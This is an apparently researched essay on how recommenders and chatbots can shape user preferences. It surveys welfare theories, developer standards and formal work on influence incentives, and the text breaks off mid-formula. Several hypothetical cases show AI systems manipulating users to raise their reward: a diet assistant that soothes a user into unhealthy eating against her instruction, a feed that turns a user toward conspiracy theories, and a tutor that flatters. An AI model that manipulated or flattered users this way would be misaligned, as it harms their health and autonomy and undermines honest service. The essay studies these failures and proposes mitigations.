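*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them. By consuming less, these users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions while still getting some value from the platform. This works only if they notice the influence and object to it.

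### Alice's diet assistant

An AI system may also change the user's judgement so that they no longer object to its influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. However, its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore calms her fears and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice eventually becomes truly satisfied and endorses the assistant's influence, though the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

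If her final judgement is the test, the assistant has benefited Alice, but she reached that judgement because the assistant changed how she judges. The man's case was easier because the feed changed what he does at midnight without changing what he thinks in the morning. Alice no longer has a judgement that is independent of the assistant's influence. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't represent her situation, since it holds the reflective self's preferences fixed.

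One reply is to rely on Alice's judgement from before the assistant influenced it. This gives the expected answer in her case, but earlier judgements can be bad. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial judgement would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If his assistant persuades him to become one and he then hates it, following his earlier judgement would still mean keeping him writing.

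Requiring full information handles some of these cases better. If Alice approves only because the assistant has convinced her that her diet is safe, the facts would change her mind, so her present approval doesn't count. But the assistant might instead have left her beliefs accurate and changed how much she cares about her health. She would then know the risks and still think the burgers were worth it, as some people do without an AI system's influence, so more facts about nutrition would not change her mind.

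The view is also hard to apply in practice. Nobody can interview a fully informed Alice, so a designer has to guess what she would say. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing one set of preferences as the correct one is itself a value judgement, and that people may aspire to states of mind they cannot reach.

Alice could instead learn where her new attitude came from. Suppose she finds out that the company trained the assistant to maximise her satisfaction and that soothing her worked best. If she would then disown her new calm, her approval was not a reliable sign of benefit. The woman learning Portuguese, by contrast, could read a full account of how her tutor chose each exercise and still be glad that she likes Portuguese radio.

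I would call this the best of the three replies, except that some people judge the origins of their desires too leniently or too harshly.

Someone might reject a harmless taste because it came from an embarrassing advertisement. And by the end, Alice may no longer mind that the assistant soothed her, because its influence could also have changed how she feels about being soothed.

The pattern of approval also does not settle whether Alice benefited. Suppose her original rules had come from an exaggerated fear of food, and the assistant had eased that fear. The earlier Alice would still have objected and the later Alice would still have approved, but many people would call this help. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal examples, where a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

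The view is most convincing when a person's earlier and later judgements agree and the person knows how the change came about. The Portuguese lessons pass this test, but Alice's assistant doesn't. When the judgements conflict, as they do for Charlie and the poet, supporters of the view need a further reason to trust one over the other. Requiring agreement in every case would be safe, but formal objectives that require it can rule out almost all influence.

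People can also say in advance how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such meta-preferences, which are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, might help to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. Alice expressed one when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. But the assistant would be wrong to keep refusing if her doctor later told her that the diet was no longer necessary.

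### Developers' written standards

AI developers have begun to write this view into their instructions for chatbots. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. They want Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection".

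Their example is a request for code. Someone who only needs the code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. By this standard, a chatbot could just translate a letter for a tourist, but it should probably give the woman learning Portuguese a chance to try first. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

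Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. They also ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. For this, they draw on what people have generally learned about being good for one another, including that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful.

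OpenAI's standards put more weight on users' own decisions and on which goals a model may pursue. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists pursuing the wrong objective as one of the main risks of an assistant. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can override. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and should not steer them to serve an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a commitment to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this commitment requires deciding which time on the site is beneficial, and session length doesn't measure that.

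These documents describe what the companies intend. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they describe. A chatbot also cannot observe what a user would endorse on reflection, so it has to infer this from the conversation and whatever it remembers of earlier ones. That evidence may include attitudes the chatbot helped to create.

By the end, Alice endorses her reliance on her assistant, so a standard of reflective endorsement gives a clear verdict only if it specifies which version of Alice should reflect. The constitution's concern for long-term flourishing counts against the assistant more directly, because her diet is damaging her health. But that is a judgement about what is good for Alice, and it does not depend on her approval.

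## The view that benefit means meeting genuine needs

On the third view, the damage to Alice's health is enough to show that her assistant has harmed her. Some things are good for people whatever they have come to want, and a feedback loop benefits its users when it helps them get those things.

The view's main attraction is that a system cannot easily count as beneficial by changing what its users want. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, argues that if the institutions that meet people's wants also shape those wants, the wants are not an independent standard for judging the institutions. He was writing about markets, but the argument applies equally to a feed that helps create a taste for crash videos and then satisfies it.

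### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) divides theories of welfare into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and the bad things might include being deceived or manipulated.

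Parfit tests the desire theories with a case that works like a harmful feedback loop. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you would always have enough of the drug to satisfy it. The injections would be neither pleasant nor painful, and the desire would become painful only if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict.

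Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 9 and the wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 3. If a theory adds the strengths of fulfilled desires and subtracts those of unfulfilled ones, the addict has a net gain of 6 a day, or 2,190 after a year. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug has made the addict's life better. By the same arithmetic, a feed could benefit the man just by giving him a nightly craving for crash videos and an endless supply of them.

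Parfit favours counting only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference, both before and after the first injection, is to be free of the drug. The theory could instead ignore desires that people would prefer not to have, but someone in great pain would prefer not to have their strong desire for it to stop, so the theory would then imply that the pain isn't bad for them.

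The other theories avoid the problem more directly. A hedonist can point out that the injections bring no pleasure. For the crash videos, a hedonist would weigh the man's enjoyment at midnight against how he feels the next day. On an objective list theory, satisfying the craving doesn't benefit the man unless he gains something good from the videos.

Global preferences give a clear answer only if they stay the same. The philosopher Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) describes a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that happens. Afterwards all their desires are satisfied, and they become lethargic because they no longer want to change anything. Judged by their later desires, the alteration would be the best thing that ever happened to them. Judging it by their earlier desires would count against it, but would also count against most of the changes involved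 in growing up.

Forrester's solution is to give more weight to satisfying desires for things that are more worth having. What is worth having can vary between individuals (dog food is worth having for a dog), but it doesn't depend on what they currently want. A desire theorist who accepts this standard has moved some way towards an objective list theory.

### What makes something a need

Need is a narrower idea than objective good, because people can live decent lives without many good things. It also has two senses, one that depends on a person's goals and one that doesn't. The woman learning Portuguese needs a dictionary if she wants to read a difficult novel, but she needs sleep whatever she wants to do.

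Some philosophers deny that the difference matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Barry held that every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", so only the end, Y, matters morally. David Wiggins replied that this blurs the distinction between instrumental and categorical needs. An instrumental need can serve almost any purpose, as when an arsonist needs a match. A categorical need serves the purpose of avoiding harm, which is part of what the word "need" means in this sense.

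Wiggins then called a need vital if going without would cause serious harm, the need is hard to change and there are few substitutes. Colton, in *To Have a Need*, considers this account inadequate and argues that people also need whatever reduces danger. A cyclist, for example, needs a helmet even on days when she doesn't fall off.

In a 1984 essay, Frankfurt sorted needs by their relation to desire. Some depend on a desire the person could choose not to have, such as needing a ticket because one wants to see a film. Others depend on a desire the person cannot get rid of, such as an addict's need for a drug. Others don't depend on desire at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt argued that going without harms the addict and the patient, so their needs have a moral force that the filmgoer's lacks.

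Parfit's example of addiction shows a problem with the third view, because a feedback loop can create needs as well as wants. Once the addict depends on the drug, missing an injection causes pain. A designer who only counted the needs a system meets would credit the supplier for relieving a need the supplier had created. The designer therefore also has to compare the addict's situation with a baseline in which the first injection never happened. The addict would then have had no need for the others and would have been no worse off.

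Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, define serious harm as a fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation. They conclude that people have two basic needs that must be met to take part in any form of life, whatever their goals, which are physical health and autonomy. They define autonomy as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. In a later paper, Gough lists what people everywhere require to meet these needs, including nutritious food, housing, education and "significant primary relationships".

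Gough emphasises that needs can be fully met, and that meeting one need doesn't make up for failing to meet another. Beyond some point, more food does nothing for a person's health, and education doesn't help someone who is starving. In the weighted sums that recommenders maximise, by contrast, another hour of viewing can always raise the score, and enough clicks can outweigh any number of complaints.

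Whether someone needs a thing also depends on facts about the person and the thing, not on the person's attitude. Gough notes that a diabetic needs insulin even if they don't know it exists.

Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, argues that part of some people's well-being consists in meeting personal needs, which arise from their own commitments and aren't universal. A violinist, for example, might need to play the violin, though most people don't. If Fardell is right, a system that leads someone to a lifelong commitment may also change what that person needs, so health and autonomy aren't a complete test of whether the system benefits them.

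### The fox, the grapes and the fox's hunger

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their desires to what they can get. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so Elster doubts that the fox's preference can justify keeping them from him.

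The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Deprived people may lower their desires and accept their fate, so a measure of satisfied wants makes their lives look better than they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it as unhealthy, though clean water would have been good for them before then too.

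A recommender can cause adaptation by limiting what people see. If a feed shows the man only crash videos for long enough, he may stop looking for anything else, and his clicks will then make the feed look perfectly suited to him. Gough points out that adaptation can also raise people's desires. In rich societies, people come to want more and more without becoming more satisfied.

Adapted preferences can also be reasonable. If a pianist loses the use of one hand, takes up conducting and comes to love it, her preference has adapted to what was possible, but she has no need to be talked out of it. Some philosophers would distinguish her from the fox by asking whether she approves of the change on reflection. Others would ask whether the change happened without her awareness, since people who deliberately reshape their own desires may gain autonomy by doing so. Both tests are hard to apply to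 Alice, who may learn how her assistant changed her and still approve because it also changed how she judges.

A different test, based on need, is whether people still lack something they must have. In the French poet La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster quotes, the fox is nearly dying of hunger. He needs food, and deciding that the grapes are sour doesn't feed him. But the food doesn't have to be grapes, so if he catches a hen, he loses very little by despising them. Similarly, the conductor still has work that uses her abilities, but the villagers went on drinking dirty water.

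### What meets a need and what only seems to

The grapes and the hen are what the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef called satisfiers, the things people use to meet a need. Gough adopts the distinction between needs and satisfiers to explain why needs can be the same everywhere even though ways of life differ. Everyone needs food and shelter, but people eat many cuisines and live in many kinds of homes.

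Max-Neef also described pseudo-satisfiers, which give people a false sense that they have met a need and can eventually make it harder to meet. One of his examples was the status symbol, which seems to provide an identity. A satisfier can also meet one need so thoroughly that it gets in the way of others, as when an overprotective family keeps a child safe but prevents the child from learning to cope alone.

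A chatbot tutor could do the same by praising every sentence and keeping the exercises easy. The woman may then feel more and more capable without her Portuguese improving. A test with an unfamiliar speaker would reveal this, but asking her how capable she feels would not.

This is a problem for self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory proposes that all humans share three psychological needs, which researchers usually measure by asking people how they feel. Autonomy means regulating and endorsing one's own actions. Competence is feeling able to achieve things and deal with one's surroundings. Relatedness is feeling cared for by other people and significant to them.

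For *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures* (2015), Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues asked 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States how far they agreed with statements about three needs: having real choices, doing things well and being close to people who care about them. In all four countries, those who reported that each need was satisfied also tended to report higher well-being. The association was about as strong among people who had little desire for more choice, competence or closeness.

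That last result supports the needs view, because it suggests that these things matter even to people who don't especially want them. But it is a correlation between people's answers, so it can't show that competence causes well-being or the reverse. Someone in a good mood may rate both highly. The answers are least reliable where a system has an incentive to influence them, as the flattering tutor does.

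### A widower and his companion chatbot

A hypothetical widower lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every evening. At first he used it to pass the time, but after three months he looks forward to it all day. If he also sees his friends and phones his sister more often because the chatbot encouraged him to, all the theories can count this as a benefit. They disagree if he instead stops going to his weekly card game because the chatbot is easier company.

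| Theory | What matters | Is he better off without the card game? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How pleasant his life is | Yes, if he enjoys the chats more than he enjoyed the cards |
| Desires added together | How many of his desires he satisfies, and how strong they are | Probably, because he has a strong new desire and satisfies it every evening |
| Global preferences | Which life he prefers as a whole | No, if he still wants friends; unclear if he has stopped wanting them |
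| Objective goods | Friendship, knowledge and so on | Probably not, unless a chatbot can be a friend |
| Needs | Whether he has the relationships he must have to function | No, if the players were his last close companions; otherwise he may be no worse off |

The objective list view and the needs view can differ because needs have a threshold. If he loses one of several friendships, he loses something good, but he may still have all the company he needs. Whether the chatbot benefits him also depends on what he would have without it. If he were housebound and had no visitors, every theory in the table could count an evening with the chatbot as better for him than an evening of silence.

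Whether the chatbot is a satisfier or a pseudo-satisfier depends on what relatedness requires. The chatbot may provide relatedness if the user only needs to feel cared for, but that feeling isn't enough if he must actually matter to someone.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey data from 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used chatbots socially. They sorted them into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI mostly as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. The groups with closer bonds reported that their need for relatedness was much better met, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI may meet immediate relational needs without resolving a deeper lack of human connection.

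The data come from a single survey, so they can't show whether the chatbots changed anyone's loneliness. Lonelier people may also form closer bonds with chatbots, which could hide a benefit. The survey does count against the objection that these relationships depend on users mistaking software for a being that feels, since users could form deep companionships without attributing a mind to the AI. The concern about losing human contact is harder to dismiss, because *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of Character.AI users, reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with other people.

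### Who decides what people need?

If the widower says he is happier with the chatbot than he was with the card players, it may seem arrogant to tell him he is wrong. The philosopher James Griffin illustrated this objection with the example of a group of scholars who have to choose between extending their library and buying exercise equipment. Exercise looks like a need, while the extension serves only an informed desire. But the scholars value the library more, and Griffin thought it would be odd if others were obliged to give them the equipment instead. The scholars know better than an outsider how much health they are willing to give up for their work.

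The objection is more serious when the outsider is a technology company. A doctor who misjudges a patient's needs makes one mistake, and the patient can argue. A company that trains a wrong theory of human needs into a chatbot repeats the mistake with millions of people, most of whom will never learn that the theory exists. The company may also profit from the needs it chooses to recognize. If it decides that everyone needs daily companionship, it can justify selling more companionship as meeting that need.

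People also disagree deeply about what a good life requires. A hermit, for example, may have good reasons for living with almost no human company. In *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on Doyal and Gough's book, Soper identifies a dilemma for any universal list of needs. An abstract list offends fewer people but does little to guide policy, while a more specific list invites the charge that it reflects its author's culture. The claim that everyone needs relationships is easy to accept, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to encourage the widower to go back to his card game.

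Defenders can reply that people often disagree about satisfiers. One person might meet the need for recreation by listening to music, and another by walking in the mountains. A theory of needs also doesn't require experts to decide everything. Gough argues that expert knowledge has to be combined with the experience of the people concerned, though he doesn't extend this to the general character of basic needs. His list of needs includes autonomy, so overriding people's choices can deprive them of something they need. The scholars could also get some exercise without the equipment, and if they already get enough to avoid serious harm, the decision can rest on their preference for books.

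Another reply is that judging a choice to be wrong is different from intervening in it. A friend can believe that the widower is making a mistake and still think that the decision is his. This distinction works well for friends but is harder to apply to AI systems, because the training objective directly affects what the system does. A chatbot that never mentions the card game also influences him, as does one trained on his approval.

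These replies make the needs view more convincing as a minimum standard than as a complete guide. The view gives a good reason to worry when a system makes people lose sleep or their last friendships, even if they like using it, but it helps a designer much less in choosing between two harmless videos, where the user's own taste seems a good enough guide.

### Well-being as a target for language models

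In 2026, some researchers proposed making well-being an explicit goal for AI. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers the whole economy. She observes that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create or narrow. She therefore defines a system's value as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. As in Gough's theory, gains in one area don't compensate for falling below a critical threshold in another. Ruan doesn't offer a formula or a method for training models.

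Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that providers of language models offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They accept that immediate preference is a reasonable objective for tasks such as coding and summarising, but they worry about personal advice and emotional support, where a pleasing answer may not be helpful.

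One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user once that the other person is probably busy does no harm, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A training method that scores one reply at a time doesn't measure that delay.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could register whether an AI system meets users' genuine needs. The first, which takes the fewest resources, scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. The second takes more resources because it trains another model to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how things will turn out for the user. Each reply's reward is the change it makes to that prediction, so a reply that raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2. In the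 right mathematical form, these extra rewards speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall. The third takes the most resources and compares whole conversations by what users report later, such as whether they regret a decision.

To limit paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. An optional mode may also fail to reach many of the people it could help most, if users ignore it as they ignore most controls on their feeds.

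Their choice of outcomes raises a problem that user control doesn't solve. They suggest measuring outcomes such as reduced regret, progress toward goals and satisfaction with life. But a model could reduce regret by helping a user make a better decision or by persuading the user that there was nothing to regret. It could improve progress toward goals by encouraging easier goals. Alice's assistant might score well on both measures this way. It would be harder to use persuasion to improve Alice's blood pressure or the woman's ability to follow a stranger speaking Portuguese, though each measures only a small part of how well a life is going.

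## The view that influence on preferences must itself be limited

The fourth view holds that designers should limit how far a system can change people's preferences, even if the changed person would approve. A system that changes people can change both what they choose to keep using and what they endorse on reflection. A list of human needs is harder for the system to influence, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Limiting the system's influence avoids having to choose who decides whether a change is good for the user.

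A system can change users' preferences without anyone intending it. An influence incentive exists when the behaviour that scores best under a training objective changes what the user wants. For example, engineers who reward a feed for total watch time may only want it to find videos a user likes. But if the user would watch more after developing a taste for crash videos, the highest-scoring feed is one that gives them that taste.

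### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S and actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a planning horizon of H steps. Because R stays the same throughout, this model suits a game of chess better than it suits a person whose judgement changes.

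Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice's diet assistant, let the judge change too. They define a Dynamic Reward MDP as

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

where Θ is the set of mental states the user could come to be in. Each state θ covers everything that affects how the user rates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes

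$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action at time t can change the user as well as the situation. The user in state θ gives each step the score R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and two versions of the same person can score the same step differently. A user can also rate what should happen when they are in some other state. Someone might say, for example, that they would not want to see conspiracy theories even if they came to enjoy them.

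### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob is such a person. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original state.

| Who is judging | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

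Suppose the training objective adds up Bob's approval at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The original Bob rates the first conspiracy video −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy videos therefore earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them earns 10H. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the best policy never shows them. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

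Many recommenders use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to raise their total reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that when the reward is engagement, such a recommender in effect optimises real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and say that Bob ends up happier. This assumes that 100 points from the original Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the conspiracy theorist he becomes, which would be hard to establish. If the original Bob knew how the scores added up, he could protect himself by rating the first video −10,000, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings.

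Maximizing real-time reward can also go against a preference that never changes. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the system changes them, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. The person prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after. But over ten steps, the highest-scoring policy influences the person in the first nine and earns 185, compared with 50 for leaving them alone, because the changed person rates both options 20 points higher.

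The numbers in Bob's case can also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now, but once energised she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the scores and the transitions can treat them differently.

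### Derek, the reluctant poet

One fix is to rate every step by Bob's original preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward. This protects him because he originally rates conspiracy videos at −100, even if he would later come to like them. But the outcome depends on when the system learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy keeps him one and leads him back to conspiracy theories if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, because by the next update he may ask for more of the same.

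Initial reward can also favour changing the preferences it relies on. Derek, the would-be poet, hates a poet's life once his assistant has persuaded him to try it. He then rates each further step at −10, but the best policy under initial reward keeps encouraging him, because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried it.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. The table shows the best policy under each objective, assuming at least three steps, for Bob, who starts with no interest in conspiracy theories, and for Derek, who starts out wanting to be a poet.

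| Objective | What it rewards | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval of each step by the user at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours turning users into people who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Approval of every step by the user at the end | Converts him | Encourages him | Ignores everything the user thought earlier |
| Initial reward | Approval of every step by the user at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Locks in early preferences and can make the later user miserable |
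| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the user as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time approval, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May allow little except inaction |
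| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Approval by one version of the user, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Requires someone to choose, and can still favour influence |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes that every version of the user rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May allow nothing except inaction |

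Unless someone decides which version of each man's preferences is correct, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid influencing either man's preferences. Neither objective would influence Diana to get off the couch, either.

Final reward gives the system the most freedom. The system converts Bob even when there is only one step, because that step creates the conspiracy theorist who then rates it. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, since an answer can influence the person about to judge it.

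### Why changing the planning horizon does not remove the incentive

A short planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence, as with Bob, who is safe when the system plans two steps ahead but not when it plans three. A system that plans two steps ahead cannot learn to change someone in a way that takes ten steps, and it has no reason to make a change that is rewarded only after its horizon ends. But it also cannot take later harm into account, which is why short horizons tend to produce clickbait.

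A long horizon has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward for a user with two possible mental states, where the system can move the user permanently from one to the other and nothing is random. Suppose some policy can get a higher long-run average reward from the changed user than any policy can get from the unchanged one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the user, because making the change loses only a limited amount of reward, while the gain continues for as long as the system operates.

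Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the arithmetic is similar. If he rated the first video at −10,000, the best policy would still convert him once the horizon reached 113 steps.

Some influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one example, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence scores higher than inaction only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An operator who lengthened the horizon from 5 steps to 10 to discourage clickbait could therefore accidentally introduce this influence.

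Engineers may not know how long a system's horizon is. A recommender might choose one video at a time but base each choice on how long it predicts the whole session will last. Carroll and colleagues show that if these predictions are accurate enough and the operator keeps retraining them on data from the latest version, the recommender ends up with the same policy that long-horizon training would have found. In practice, prediction errors and later reordering of the feed may weaken this effect.

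### Influence that every version of the user would accept

Carroll and colleagues also propose a direct test of whether influence is acceptable. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and EU_θ(π) is the expected total score when the user in state θ rates every step. Every version of the user must therefore rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. ParetoUD adds that no other passing policy may be better for one version of the user and at least as good for all the rest.

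The test allows some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar rule for nudges, which steer people's decisions towards particular outcomes. Paul and Sunstein had argued that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement. He suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens, a test that Alice's assistant fails.

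Unambiguous desirability is stricter than Pettigrew's rule because Θ contains every state the system could bring about, including those it never does. For example, a badly designed tutor could make the woman learning Portuguese hate languages. That version of her might rate even excellent lessons below having no tutor. Excellent lessons would then fail the test, even though they would never have made her hate languages. The test tends to be hardest for the most powerful systems to pass, because they can change people in more ways and so have to satisfy more versions of them.

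Inaction may be the right outcome for some systems. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing except inaction passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. But Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always passes and that the test would probably recommend it often. Inaction can also be a poor choice, as it may be for Diana.

### Removing the incentive or penalising the change

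A less restrictive approach is to stop rewarding the system for changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats preferences as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify which ones are desirable and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Its method scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under a default action. If a feed shows the man crash videos, the score depends on how much they would appeal to the person he would otherwise have become. Extra clicks from a new taste don't raise the score, so the feed has no incentive to create one.

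The feed may still change his taste as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have to assume that preferences are stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. This assumption is demanding, and Carroll and colleagues point out that even Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender doesn't seem to satisfy it.

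Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise the change itself. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. They then train the recommender to maximise the sum over time of

$$u_t^{\top} x_t + \nu_1\, u_0^{\top} x_t + \nu_2\, (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^{\top} x_t$$

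where x_t describes the item the user picks at time t. The first term measures how well the item suits the user's current preferences u_t. The second uses the preferences they started with, u_0, and the third uses those they would have developed if they had received random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two terms count. A recommender that creates a new taste can do well on the first term but tends to do badly on the others.

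They tested the method on simulated users who became more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows average total scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The short-horizon recommenders considered only the next step.

| Preferences used to score the items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
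|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but that engagement came largely from tastes users did not have at the start. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% but made the recommendations suit users' initial preferences far better.

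A real company cannot observe preferences directly, so it would have to rely on the predictive model. When the researchers trained the recommenders on that model's simulated users, the penalised one still scored much better overall. But the model estimated the unpenalised one's combined score on the three measures at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company using the model would therefore have ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated how poorly the unpenalised one performed.

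The researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and the measures that improved were the ones they had trained for. The experiment shows that a penalty can keep simulated preferences close to a chosen path, but not that real users would be better off if their preferences followed that path.

### A budget for influence

With a penalty, a large enough gain in engagement can still pay for a large change in the user. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits. At each time t, they measure the distance d between the preferences they would expect under the system's policy π and those they would expect under a baseline policy π₀:

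$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

They allow a policy only if

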